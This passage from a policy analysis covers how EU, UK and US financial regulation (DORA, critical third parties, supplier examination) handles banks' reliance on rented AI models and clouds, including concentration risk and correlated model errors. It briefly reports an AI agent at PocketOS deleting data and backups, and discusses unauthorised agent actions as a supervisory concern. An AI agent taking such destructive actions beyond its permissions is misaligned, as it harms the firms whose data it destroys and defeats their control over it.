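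The ESAs encourage firms to strengthen prevention, detection and their management of attacks. For prevention, they suggest complete inventories of technology, including APIs and AI components, tighter access permissions and quicker patching. For detection, they suggest moving from periodic to continuous scanning and monitoring. To manage an attack, they advise firms to protect their backups, rehearse the failure of several systems together and involve the board continuously. Firms should do all this in proportion to their size and risk. The ESAs state that the annex of examples creates no additional requirements.

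None of the examples covers a model that starts giving worse answers while a firm is using it. The ESAs come closest when they ask firms to review their risk limits in light of both their own use of frontier models and their indirect exposure to them. Some of the security advice would still help with other failures. An inventory of AI components would include the assistant in the document-management program, and narrow permissions would limit the damage from an agent like the one at PocketOS.

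The ESAs' advice on patching fits rented models badly. They want firms to apply urgent patches quickly and automatically, after enough testing and with a way to roll back. A bank can do that with software it runs itself, but it may be unable to delay or reverse a change to a rented model.

The statement puts no new legal duty on developers. *Frontier AI and DORA*, by Goodwin, a law firm that acts for technology suppliers, confirms this but predicts that the statement will affect suppliers through their customers. Goodwin expects banks to ask about a model's limitations and failure modes, the governance of its development, its subcontractors and its cloud infrastructure. Questions about failure modes would go further than the ESAs' own examples. Suppliers outside the EU should expect such questions too, since the duty to ask falls on the European customer. A developer that answers poorly may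 lose the sale, but it does not breach DORA.

### What British firms know about the AI they buy

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA published on 26 October, offers some of the best evidence on how well firms can carry out these duties. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version. The regulators warned against comparing the results directly with earlier years because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. The results describe the participating firms, not the whole industry.

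*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Suppliers provided 39% of all reported AI systems. The share of systems rated highly material fell from 16% to about 7% over the same two years, but their number rose. These figures imply that the number of highly material systems bought from suppliers grew by more than half among responding firms, though some of that growth was probably due to the change in the sample.

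Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems developed in-house. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. The firms rated themselves, and "deep knowledge" overstates how well anyone, including the developer, understands a frontier model. But firms would have little reason to overrate their knowledge only of the systems they built, so the gap is probably real.

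Firms already had this problem in 2024, when the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* reported that 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of third-party models. Those models now do more of firms' important work.

The most common governance difficulty in the 2026 survey was applying model risk management to vendors' models, which 54% of respondents picked, while 49% picked overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews. Without monitoring, a firm with a policy and a good contract can still miss unannounced changes to a vendor's model.

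British regulators had raised the subject shortly before. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, covered the FCA's warning in October. Banks have reason to use vendor assurances, since they could hardly audit every supplier from scratch, but an assurance usually covers what the supplier chose to test. In addition, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI.

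### Whether responsibility without access means anything

It seems odd to hold a bank responsible for a change to a rented model that the bank could neither foresee nor prevent. The survey supports this objection, because four in five firms rely on their suppliers' word for the information they would need to exercise that responsibility. On this view, the outsourcing principle lets a supervisor blame the bank, while the company that caused the failure has no duty to the supervisor.

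A bank chooses where to use a model, even if it has no say in how the developer trains it. It can refuse a service whose supplier won't answer questions, keep a loan officer between the model and the applicant, or replace the service if results get worse. Wraight quotes a similar argument from techUK, a trade body for technology companies, that financial firms don't need to own their technology to control it. techUK's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but their interest doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

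The survey also suggests that firms use this power. In the full survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. According to DIGIT, no more than 9% used or expected to use agents for any one of several sensitive tasks, such as starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Doubts about how well agents work may account for some of this restraint, but it would still be hard to explain if these firms did not take their responsibility seriously.

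The reply is strongest before the purchase and gets weaker afterwards. Limiting a service protects applicants even when the bank knows very little about the model, because a loan officer can catch a bad rejection without knowing why it happened. But the bank must discover that something has gone wrong before it can replace a service. Even then, Abraham and Bucknall's review of developers suggests that it can usually only switch from one opaque supplier to another.

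So the principle is fair when applied to the bank's decision to let a model screen loans and to its failure to watch the results. It achieves much less when applied to the update, because the bank has the duty but cannot do the work. Common standards would help here, most of all if they required notice of changes and test results for each version, which few banks can obtain alone. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) lists minimum standards for third-party AI providers among the ideas from roundtables that the Bank of England held with the PRA and FCA in late 2025.

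### The loan assistant as an outsourced service

Suppose the bank in the running example is in the EU. It bought the assistant from the integrator, so the integrator is its direct supplier, the host is a subcontractor, and the developer may be one too. Screening applicants is very likely a critical or important function, because defective screening could put the bank in breach of its lending obligations. If it is, the full set of contract terms applies. A British bank would be in much the same position. Its purchase would count as outsourcing because it would otherwise screen applicants itself, and it would have to notify the PRA beforehand if the outsourcing was material. American examiners would probably regard the screening as a critical activity because of its effect on customers.

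After the update, the register still lists the right companies, the assistant still meets its uptime target and the integrator has hired no new subcontractor. The bank's best protection would be a target based on its own tests. If the contract required the assistant to approve at least 880 of the 1,000 good borrowers in the bank's test file, the integrator would be in breach, because the new version approves only 840. The integrator would also have had to warn the bank of any development that threatened the target, which would give it a good reason to run the test before adopting a new version.

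Without such a term, the bank can rely only on its own monitoring. Once it finds the fault, it can use whatever termination rights it has and follow its exit plan. It probably doesn't have to report the episode as a major incident, because the update didn't compromise anyone's security. The rejected applicants get no compensation under DORA, and unless the bank reviews its past decisions, they may never learn that a software update led to their rejection. The consumer chat app involves no financial firm, so its maker can choose a model, a host and contract terms without meeting any of these requirements.

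## When regulators supervise the supplier directly

Outsourcing rules apply to a supplier only through its customers' contracts. A large cloud company can refuse the terms that one bank wants, and no bank can see how many of its competitors would stop working if the same supplier failed. To address both problems, the EU and the UK have since January 2025 allowed their financial authorities to designate suppliers that many firms depend on and supervise them directly, even though these suppliers need no financial licence to provide their services. British law calls such a supplier a "critical third party", and the EU's DORA calls it a "critical ICT third-party service provider".

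The authorities have so far picked mainly cloud, data and financial software companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are on neither list.

### How a supplier gets onto the EU list

The EU process starts from financial firms' registers of technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says that in the first round, the ESAs collected the register data, worked with national supervisors to assess each supplier, and notified those they considered critical. These suppliers could reply with a reasoned statement before the final decision. On 18 November 2025, the ESAs published a list of 19 companies. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), it includes large cloud companies, data-centre operators, network providers and suppliers of technology made for finance.

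Article 31 of DORA sets four criteria for the European Supervisory Authorities to use when deciding whether a supplier is critical. They consider how badly a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect financial services, and how important its customers are to the financial system. They also consider how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors, and how hard it would be to replace.

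A frontier developer could meet all four criteria, but the registers may not show it. Suppose 200 banks use one developer's model to screen payments for fraud, 50 through the developer's own API and 150 through a cloud platform. The 50 record the developer as their supplier. The other 150 record the cloud provider, and may leave out the developer if they don't regard it as a subcontractor. If all 150 leave it out, the registers link only a quarter of the banks to the developer. The developer would also be hard to replace, because each bank would have to test a rival model from scratch.

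After designation, one of the three ESAs becomes the supplier's lead overseer. According to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, the lead overseer works with a joint examination team that includes staff from national supervisors. A supplier that the ESAs have not designated can apply for designation for a €50,000 fee. The ESAs judge it by the same criteria and answer within six months.

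Some AI developers may take that route. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a DORA conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to qualify in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The officials did not set a timetable or announce any designations. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports only that DORA could eventually cover such companies.

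A developer that sells to hundreds of banks has to answer questions from each of them about its controls. It might volunteer for supervision in the hope that one examination would answer many of those questions. Its sales staff would probably also mention the supervision to prospective customers.

### Designation by the Treasury in the UK

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of firms use them.

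HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains how the Treasury designates a supplier. The Treasury normally acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA, though it can act without one. It consults the regulators and the supplier, which usually has three months to respond, and expects to decide within another three months. It then makes the designation through regulations that Parliament doesn't debate or approve.

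The first four designations of critical third parties, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November, the Treasury announced a second group of BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the total, now nine, to stay small.

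A supplier doesn't have to run a cloud to qualify. The November group includes BlackRock, which sells investment firms a technology platform called Aladdin. An integrator could also qualify if enough firms came to depend on its AI application for essential work.

### What the overseers can demand

An EU lead overseer can request documents, carry out investigations and inspect premises, including outside the EU, according to the EU's official summary of DORA. It can then recommend changes. The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. The overseer can make an inadequate answer public, but it can't order the supplier to comply.

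Under Article 35, the overseer can impose financial penalties on a supplier only for withholding information, obstructing an inspection or failing to report what it has done about a recommendation. Rejecting the recommendation does not itself bring a penalty. The European Union (2022) capped the penalties at 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion would therefore pay at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. A very large company could afford this, as it is about half a percent of a year's turnover.

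National supervisors have a stronger power, but it applies to the supplier's customers. If a supplier leaves a serious risk in place, the supervisors can make financial firms suspend or end their use of its services. The law firm TLT considers this perhaps the most significant part of the regime. The power would be difficult to use against a major cloud company, because the firms would have to move their systems elsewhere, which could cause the disruption the supervisor wants to prevent.

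Most of the largest suppliers are American, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* reports doubts about how far EU regulators can make them comply. The list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. DORA also bars financial firms from using a designated supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months, which at least gives the overseer a local company to deal with.

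British regulators can make and enforce rules for designated suppliers, rather than only issue recommendations. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares the regime's six fundamental rules to the high-level principles for financial firms. Suppliers must also run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. More detailed requirements cover areas such as supply chains, cyber security and how suppliers manage changes to a critical service.

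### How far the powers reach a model's behaviour

Both regimes are about resilience, and neither sets a standard for what a model should answer or refuse. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight covers only the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to UK financial firms. ESMA describes the EU's objective as sound management of technology risk.

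An overseer could still use these powers to learn something about behaviour. The table applies them to a designated host or developer. Its entries are interpretations of the rules, and an overseer might read the rules more broadly or narrowly.

| Power | Outage | Silent change | Harmful output | Unauthorised action by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Recovery plans and records of past outages | Release records and test results | Complaints and test results, if they bear on the quality of the service | Permission settings and activity logs |
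| Inspection | Whether backup systems work | Whether staff followed the change procedure | Little to inspect unless the controls failed | How the supplier limits what an agent can do |
| Recommendation or rule | More spare capacity | Notice and testing of updates | Hard to justify on resilience grounds alone | Narrower permissions, or a delay before deletion |
| Scenario test | The usual subject of such tests | Useful only if the scenario includes wrong answers | Useful only if the scenario includes wrong answers | Can include an agent that deletes data |
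| Incident report | Yes, if serious | Usually no | Usually no | Yes, if it seriously damages firms' data or services |

Penalties are missing from the table because the EU version punishes a lack of cooperation, whatever kind of failure the overseer is looking into.

Supervisory powers are best suited to outages. The remedies OpenAI promised after its July 2026 outage are roughly what an overseer would have recommended. The powers also suit failures involving AI agents fairly well, because limiting what software can access is ordinary security work. An overseer with power over a company like Railway could have questioned the instant deletion of backups before PocketOS lost its data.

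An overseer can best challenge silent changes by examining the supplier's procedure for making them. The British requirement on change management applies to critical services, and under DORA the lead overseer's assessment includes the quality of a service. An overseer could ask a developer for every version it has run under one API name, and ask why customers received no notice. It would have more trouble objecting that the new version gives worse answers, because the supplier could reply that it tested and documented the change properly and that the service never stopped.

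Incident reports add little here, because a decline in the quality of a model's answers doesn't clearly count as an incident under either DORA or the British rules. The British rules require serious disruption to a critical service, or a serious threat to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of firms' data and other assets.

Harmful output is the hardest kind of failure for an overseer to address, because whether a model is honest or refuses dangerous requests has no direct connection with keeping a service running. An overseer could probably step in if the answers became so bad that many firms had to stop using the model at the same time, since the effect would then resemble an outage.

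### Whether supervising a host covers the models it resells

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on both lists, and all three sell access to frontier models. In the UK, the Treasury names a designated company in public regulations but tells it by letter which of its services are material. According to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight applies only to the systemic services that a company provides to the financial sector. A bank can't learn from the regulations whether the host's AI platform is among those services, so it would have to ask the host.

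In the EU, the lead overseer focuses on services that support critical or important functions, but can look at others where necessary. If banks move lending or fraud checks onto a host's AI platform, the next examination should cover that platform without a new designation.

Even then, the overseer would mainly examine the host's own work. It could ask whether the platform has enough capacity, who can read customers' data, how the host changes its content filters, and how it tells customers that a model is about to be withdrawn. When another company developed the model, the overseer can press the host to get better information from that company, but has no power to examine how the company trained or tested the model.

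Google is a partial exception because it trains its own Gemini models. But the British designation covers only one company in the group, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, and only its systemic services to the financial sector. If those services include Gemini, the regulators can ask Google Cloud about it, though the people who train the model work elsewhere in the group.

When a bank uses Claude through Bedrock, regulators supervise the host but not the developer. If the bank buys the same model through Anthropic's own API, regulators may not supervise any supplier in the contract.

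### The argument over designating AI developers

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use powers that had existed for over a year. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

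The Bank of England rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, wrote that an AI supplier could qualify if the failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. The Bank and the committee therefore agree that the regime can cover AI developers, and disagree mainly about when it should. With less than four weeks of the year left, the Treasury has designated the big cloud companies but no specialist AI developer.

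The Bank is waiting because firms don't yet depend heavily enough on these models. Breeden reported that their use of generative and agentic AI did not yet present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, potentially rapidly. This fits the legal test, which requires the Treasury to believe that a failure could threaten the financial system as a whole. A bank can manage for a day without a tool that drafts emails, but if the same model approved payments at most of the large banks, its failure could pose that kind of threat.

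The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, has since come closer to this position. Responding to the July designations, she said there "may come a time" to consider specific AI firms, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). HSF Kramer also reports that the Mills Review, an independent review for the FCA, expects much critical financial infrastructure to run on AI by 2030.

Waiting is risky, however, because the regulators need evidence before they can recommend a designation, which then takes about six months. New rules on reporting incidents and third-party arrangements will help, but they don't take effect until 18 March 2027. If firms adopt agents as quickly as the Bank thinks possible, large banks could already rely on a developer's model while the Treasury is still consulting that developer. The regulators can start measuring this dependence before any designation, including where banks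 use the model through a host.

The best argument for designating a developer is that regulators could get information that a bank can't, such as how the developer plans capacity, tests updates and decides how much notice to give. They could also do this once for all the firms that use its models. A developer would reasonably object to the cost if few firms used its model for important work. Designation is unlikely to make lending models fair or accurate, because the regime gives regulators no standard for either.

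### Whether banks will relax

A bank may stop checking a supplier once it knows that three regulators are doing so. The Treasury tried to prevent this in its letter to the committee about the July designations. It wrote that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services, as quoted by HSF Kramer. The FCA adds that designation is not the same as authorisation, the approval a bank needs to operate.

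Suppliers may encourage the mistake. TLT warns that they could cite regulatory oversight to refuse contractual audit rights or exit terms. It compares this to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies that process data for others began to resist their customers' requirements once that law also applied to them directly. Both regimes for supervising suppliers are too new to show whether suppliers will do the same. But British firms already rely heavily on vendor assurances, so many would probably accept the argument.

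Firms remain responsible under both regimes, which may discourage some banks from becoming complacent but doesn't give them better information. DORA partly addresses this by requiring national supervisors to tell firms about the risks identified in an overseer's recommendations. A warning that a developer gives too little notice of updates would be far more useful to a bank than knowing that the developer is supervised.

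### Examining suppliers in the United States

In the United States, banking agencies use the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, as the country has no equivalent list of critical suppliers to banks. When an outside company performs certain services for a bank, the Act lets the bank's federal regulator examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The regulator doesn't have to show that the company's failure would threaten the financial system. The bank must notify the regulator within 30 days after the contract is signed or the service starts, whichever comes first.

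The Act was written when banks sent cheque sorting and bookkeeping to outside computer centres. It still covers those services and "statistical, or similar functions". A loan-screening assistant fits that description fairly well, but a developer that only licenses a model to a host could argue, as it could under DORA, that the Act doesn't cover it.

On paper, an American examiner can ask a supplier about more than resilience. An examiner who could ask a bank why its scorecard rejects creditworthy applicants can ask the same question of the integrator that screens applicants for the bank. An EU or British overseer would have to explain how the question relates to resilience.

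The difference is smaller in practice. The agencies choose which suppliers to examine, and have concentrated on technology risks such as security and continuity. Their model risk guidance excludes generative models, so an examiner at the integrator has little guidance beyond the questions in the OCC's November framework. The Act covers only work for banks and similar institutions, while DORA and the British regime include suppliers to insurers and investment firms.

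### The loan assistant's suppliers

In the bank case, the host is probably on the EU and UK lists, the integrator is probably too small to be on either, and the developer hasn't been designated. The overseers' powers would therefore apply to the host, which only kept the service running, but not to the developer, whose update caused the wrong rejections. The overseers could ask the host whether it passed on the developer's notice, which would help if the notice got lost there.

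Designating the developer would improve this somewhat. The overseer could obtain the release record and the test results, then recommend longer notice of updates and a period in which customers could keep the old version. Other banks would benefit at the next update. But the overseer would first have to learn that something had gone wrong. Probably neither the developer nor the bank would have to report an incident, so the overseer would depend on the bank to report it voluntarily, which the bank could do only if its own tests had found the fault.

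In the United States, an examiner could question the integrator directly about the rejections. None of the three systems would compensate the applicants.

None of them covers the consumer chat app. Even if the Treasury designated the developer, the British regulators could examine the model only as part of a service to financial firms. They would have no power over the version that injured the user.

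## Dependence of many firms on the same clouds and models

Choosing the most reliable supplier makes sense for a single bank, but if every bank chooses the same one, they can all lose service on the same day. Suppose ten banks can choose between one supplier with a 1% chance of a serious outage each year and ten others with a 2% chance each. If all ten banks choose the safest supplier, there is a 1% chance each year that they all lose service together. If each bank instead uses a different one of the other suppliers, its own risk doubles, but if those suppliers fail independently, the chance that at least half the banks have an outage in the same year is less than one in a million.

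Article 29 of DORA requires a financial firm to consider its own concentration risk before it signs a contract for a critical function. The firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on that supplier for other important work. Neither question covers how many other firms use the supplier, so many banks can each answer both honestly and still depend on the same model. A bank also has little reason to accept a worse supplier for the sake of other banks.

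### From clouds to models

British regulators first dealt with this problem in cloud computing. In July 2018, the Bank of England and the FCA published a discussion paper on operational resilience that covered the risk of disruption spreading through shared suppliers. By 2020, more than 65% of British financial firms used the same four companies for cloud infrastructure, according to a later Treasury policy statement. In July 2021, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that this reliance could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators gained more direct oversight, and the power to designate critical third parties followed.

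Regulators accepted that a large cloud company often ran more resilient systems than a bank could build for itself. But they worried that when one of those systems failed, it would disrupt services at the many firms that relied on it.

The Bank of England now applies similar reasoning to AI. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that advances in AI agents and open-weight models are tying the financial system more closely together "through common technologies and providers". In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main AI-related vulnerabilities. In October 2025, it added that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data.

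In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that only a fraction of the regulators it surveyed collect data on the outside AI suppliers that the firms they regulate depend on. Nearly half had no plans to start within two years.

Relying on a shared AI model is much like relying on a shared cloud when the service goes down, but the comparison works less well for the model's answers. A bank that moves a database from one cloud to another should get the same records back. If it moves loan screening from one model to another, some applicants will get a different decision even when both models work normally. This makes models harder to replace. It also means that a fault in a shared model's answers can affect many firms while the service stays up.

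### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the combined share of the three largest suppliers. It is easy to understand but doesn't show how the three compare in size. A top-three share of 79% could mean one company with 77% and two with 1% each, or three with about 26% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) separates these cases by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. If many tiny suppliers share the other 21%, the market with one dominant supplier scores about 5,930 and the more even market about 2,080. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

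Neither figure measures substitutability, which is how quickly and cheaply customers could move elsewhere. That depends partly on how many of them try to move at once. If a supplier that serves 60% of a market fails, its rivals would need two and a half times their usual capacity to take on all its customers. One bank's plan to switch may therefore be realistic only if the other banks don't switch at the same time.

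Measured dependence on shared suppliers also varies by layer of the supply chain. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), writing in CCAF's report, divide the AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud services, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models) and applications. Suppose 100 banks buy loan-screening software from five integrators, 20 banks each. If four of the integrators use one developer's model, the fifth uses another's, and both models run on the same cloud, then 80 banks depend on one model and all 100 depend on one cloud.

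| Layer | How the 100 banks divide | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 20 on each of five | 2,000 |
| Model | 80 on one, 20 on the other | 6,800 |
| Cloud | All 100 on one | 10,000 |

A supervisor who looked only at the software contracts would see five competitors of equal size. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) also notes that firms with different software suppliers can end up relying on the same model or cloud.

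### What the surveys found

In their 2024 survey of 118 firms, the Bank of England and FCA asked each firm to list its top three outside providers of cloud services, models and data. The three providers named most often in each category made up 73% of those listed for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. In 2022, the shares were somewhat above 73% for cloud, 18% for models and 25% for data.

According to DIGIT, the top three providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and compute relationships in the 2026 survey. The rise from 73% may mean little, because the mix of firms changed and "cloud and compute" may be a broader category than "cloud". The earlier jump in the models figure is more likely to reflect a real change. ChatGPT and its main rivals arrived between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, and firms that had bought specialised models from many suppliers could then buy a general one from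 a few.

CCAF's survey has more recent data on model use, though the 615 respondents to this question come from many countries and include regulators and AI vendors as well as financial firms. Respondents could choose several providers, and 69% used OpenAI's models, 47% Google's and 32% Anthropic's. The BIS economists say that five providers supply more than 80% of the models respondents use. In CCAF's published counts, the top five account for about 68% of all choices, so the two figures were probably calculated differently.

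If each choice counts as one unit of market share, CCAF's numbers give an HHI of about 1,250, well below the American threshold, even though more than two-thirds of respondents use the same company. The index counts a firm that uses three models as having spread its risk, but if the firm needs all three for different jobs, a failure of any one will interrupt some of its work.

These surveys also give a model that drafts newsletters the same weight as one that approves payments. A firm that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft might name only Microsoft. A better measure would weight each relationship by the function it supports and trace it to the underlying model and cloud. DORA's registers contain some of that information for Europe, but they have the same gaps about developers that affect designation.

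Firms expect to become more exposed. Wraight reports that 40% of respondents to the 2026 British survey rated dependence on critical third parties a high or severe concern now, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years.

### The cloud outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region showed how far an outage at one supplier can spread. AWS later said the fault began in the automated system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One copy of a program was running slowly and overwrote a newer list of addresses with an out-of-date one. Another copy then deleted the out-of-date list during a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no address, so other software couldn't find it.

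Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but many other AWS services relied on the database. The system that starts new virtual machines had fallen behind, and both it and the equipment that spreads traffic between machines took much longer to recover. The disruption lasted about 14 hours.

In the UK, the AWS outage made it hard for customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland to reach their accounts, and it also affected the tax authority's website. In the United States, it disrupted the payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. The AI search company Perplexity also went down. Many of the people affected had never dealt with AWS, and for those in Britain, the faulty equipment was on another continent.

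The banks recovered within a day, and the outage didn't threaten the financial system. The outage is stronger evidence for planning around a shared supplier than for predicting a financial crisis.

### When different models make the same mistake

If many lenders use one model, a bad update can affect all their applicants at once. An applicant wrongly rejected by one bank would normally try another. If the second bank's assistant runs on the same model, it may reject them for the same reason, although the two banks bought from different integrators. Each bank sees only a slightly higher rejection rate, even when an applicant can't get a loan from any bank that uses the model.

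Using models from different developers should reduce this risk, but perhaps by less than a bank would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

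Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This makes it harder for a bank to find two excellent models with different weaknesses. Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that also accounts for shared correct answers and the probabilities that models assign to their answers.

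Some of this agreement may be less worrying than it looks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, though some are closer to the truth than others, and good models may tend to agree on those. The study also used exam questions rather than loan files, and its models are now old. It is therefore a reason to test for shared errors, but a bank can't use its 60% figure to estimate how often two current models would reject the same sound borrower.

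Models can also cause trouble by acting alike, even when none has made a mistake. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC has examined what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information. If they all decide to sell the same asset, each decision may be reasonable, but the combined sales could push prices down further and make buyers harder to find.

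### How much a second model helps

Suppose a bank's assistant wrongly rejects 5% of sound applicants, or 500 out of 10,000. The bank adds a second model with the same error rate and sends every case where the two disagree to a loan officer, who decides correctly. A sound applicant is then wrongly rejected only if both models make the mistake.

If the two models' errors are independent, the second model also rejects 5% of the 500, which leaves 25 wrong rejections, a 95% reduction. If the second model instead repeats the first one's mistake in 40% of those cases, 200 wrong rejections remain, a reduction of only 60%. If the two models always fail on the same applicants, the bank pays for a second model that removes none of the errors.

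| Chance that the second model repeats an error | Wrong rejections per 10,000 | Sound applicants sent to a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 25 | 950 |
| 40% | 200 | 600 |
| 100% | 500 | 0 |

The last column could mislead the bank, because the models disagree less often as their errors become more alike. The loan officers then have less to do, and the system seems to be working better. The bank can find out which row describes its situation by running both models on its records of past borrowers and counting the mistakes they share.

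This calculation assumes that both models check every application. Many firms would keep the second model on standby and use it only when the first is unavailable. That protects them from an outage but not from bad answers, because the standby model is not run on the cases that the first one gets wrong.

### Ways to reduce the risk

The most practical backup for an outage is often the same model at a second host. The model behaves roughly the same there, apart from differences in filters and settings, so the bank doesn't have to validate an unfamiliar one during an emergency. This works only if the second host doesn't depend on the first, and it gives no protection if the model itself is at fault. A second developer's model offers some protection against both problems, but the bank must write and maintain two sets of instructions and test two models after every update.

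A bank can test whether a backup works by running an exit test, in which it moves some of its work to the backup. A contract or a diagram can't prove that the backup works. When the bank moves a database, it can measure how long the move takes and whether any data is missing. If it switches to another model, it should also compare the decisions before and after. If supervisors had several large banks run the test on the same day, they could also learn whether the backup has enough capacity for all of them.

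Banks that share a model could also install new versions at different times. If half of them kept the old version for a month, the others might discover a fault before it reached everyone. This takes little effort where the host lets customers choose when to upgrade, but the banks that delay would wait longer for any improvements.

Portability rules make it cheaper to leave a supplier. Under the EU's Data Act, cloud providers can't charge customers for switching from 12 January 2027. This will help a bank move its files and software, but it won't make another developer's model behave the same way, so most of the cost of changing models will remain.

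Competition policy could help keep more suppliers in the market. ai@cam (2025), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argues that it could prevent customers from being locked in to dominant companies, but that the British government handles it separately from its plans for technological sovereignty. More competitors would improve resilience only if they relied on different models or clouds. Ten new applications built on the same model would give banks lower prices and better features, but a failure in that model could still disrupt all ten.

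Under direct oversight, many firms can keep using the same supplier while regulators try to make it fail less often. In the example of the ten banks, better controls that cut the chance of an outage from 1% to 0.5% would also halve the chance that all ten fail together, and no bank would have to use a worse service. The British government's July 2026 plan for AI in finance calls for an assessment of "critical AI and cloud providers" for this kind of oversight, according to techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan and the Mansion House agenda 2026* (2026). techUK thinks the wording covers AI services sold by cloud companies and could later extend to frontier developers. Such oversight would do more to prevent outages than to prevent shared mistakes.

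### Whether it matters who owns the supplier

techUK's argument that financial firms don't need to own their technology comes from a November 2026 paper that puts control and choice first. Business Quarter lists some of the proposals. Firms would use more consistent procurement and assurance processes, and their contracts would cover what happens when a developer withdraws a model. They would also build systems flexible enough to change suppliers without replacing everything. Less duplication in supplier checks would make it easier for small developers to sell to banks. An earlier techUK report, *Agents of Change* (2026), asked firms to map their dependencies and plan for substitutes, and asked technology companies to be more open.

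Others in the industry put more weight on ownership. Koopman (2026), in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*, reports a warning that Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign companies without a comprehensive sovereign strategy.

Which side is right depends on the failure. A British-owned cloud could delete its own address list just as AWS did, and a British model could make the same mistakes as its rivals. For these problems, techUK's proposals would help more than British ownership.

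techUK's case is weaker if a foreign government orders its companies to stop serving British customers. A bank that can switch freely between three American suppliers has no real choice in that case. Regulators already treat a model's origin as relevant. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that American regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines offers some protection, because nobody abroad can switch it off, and the bank could keep one for its most important work without waiting for Britain to build a frontier developer of its own.

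## Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

Duties under the EU's AI Act depend mainly on what an AI system is for. Tools that help decide who gets a loan, sort job applications or mark exams all carry the same kind of duties, whether a bank, a shop or a university uses them. Unlike the resilience rules, the Act sets requirements for how a system behaves, including how accurate it is and how it treats different groups of people. It places most of these requirements on the company that sells the system rather than the firm that uses it.

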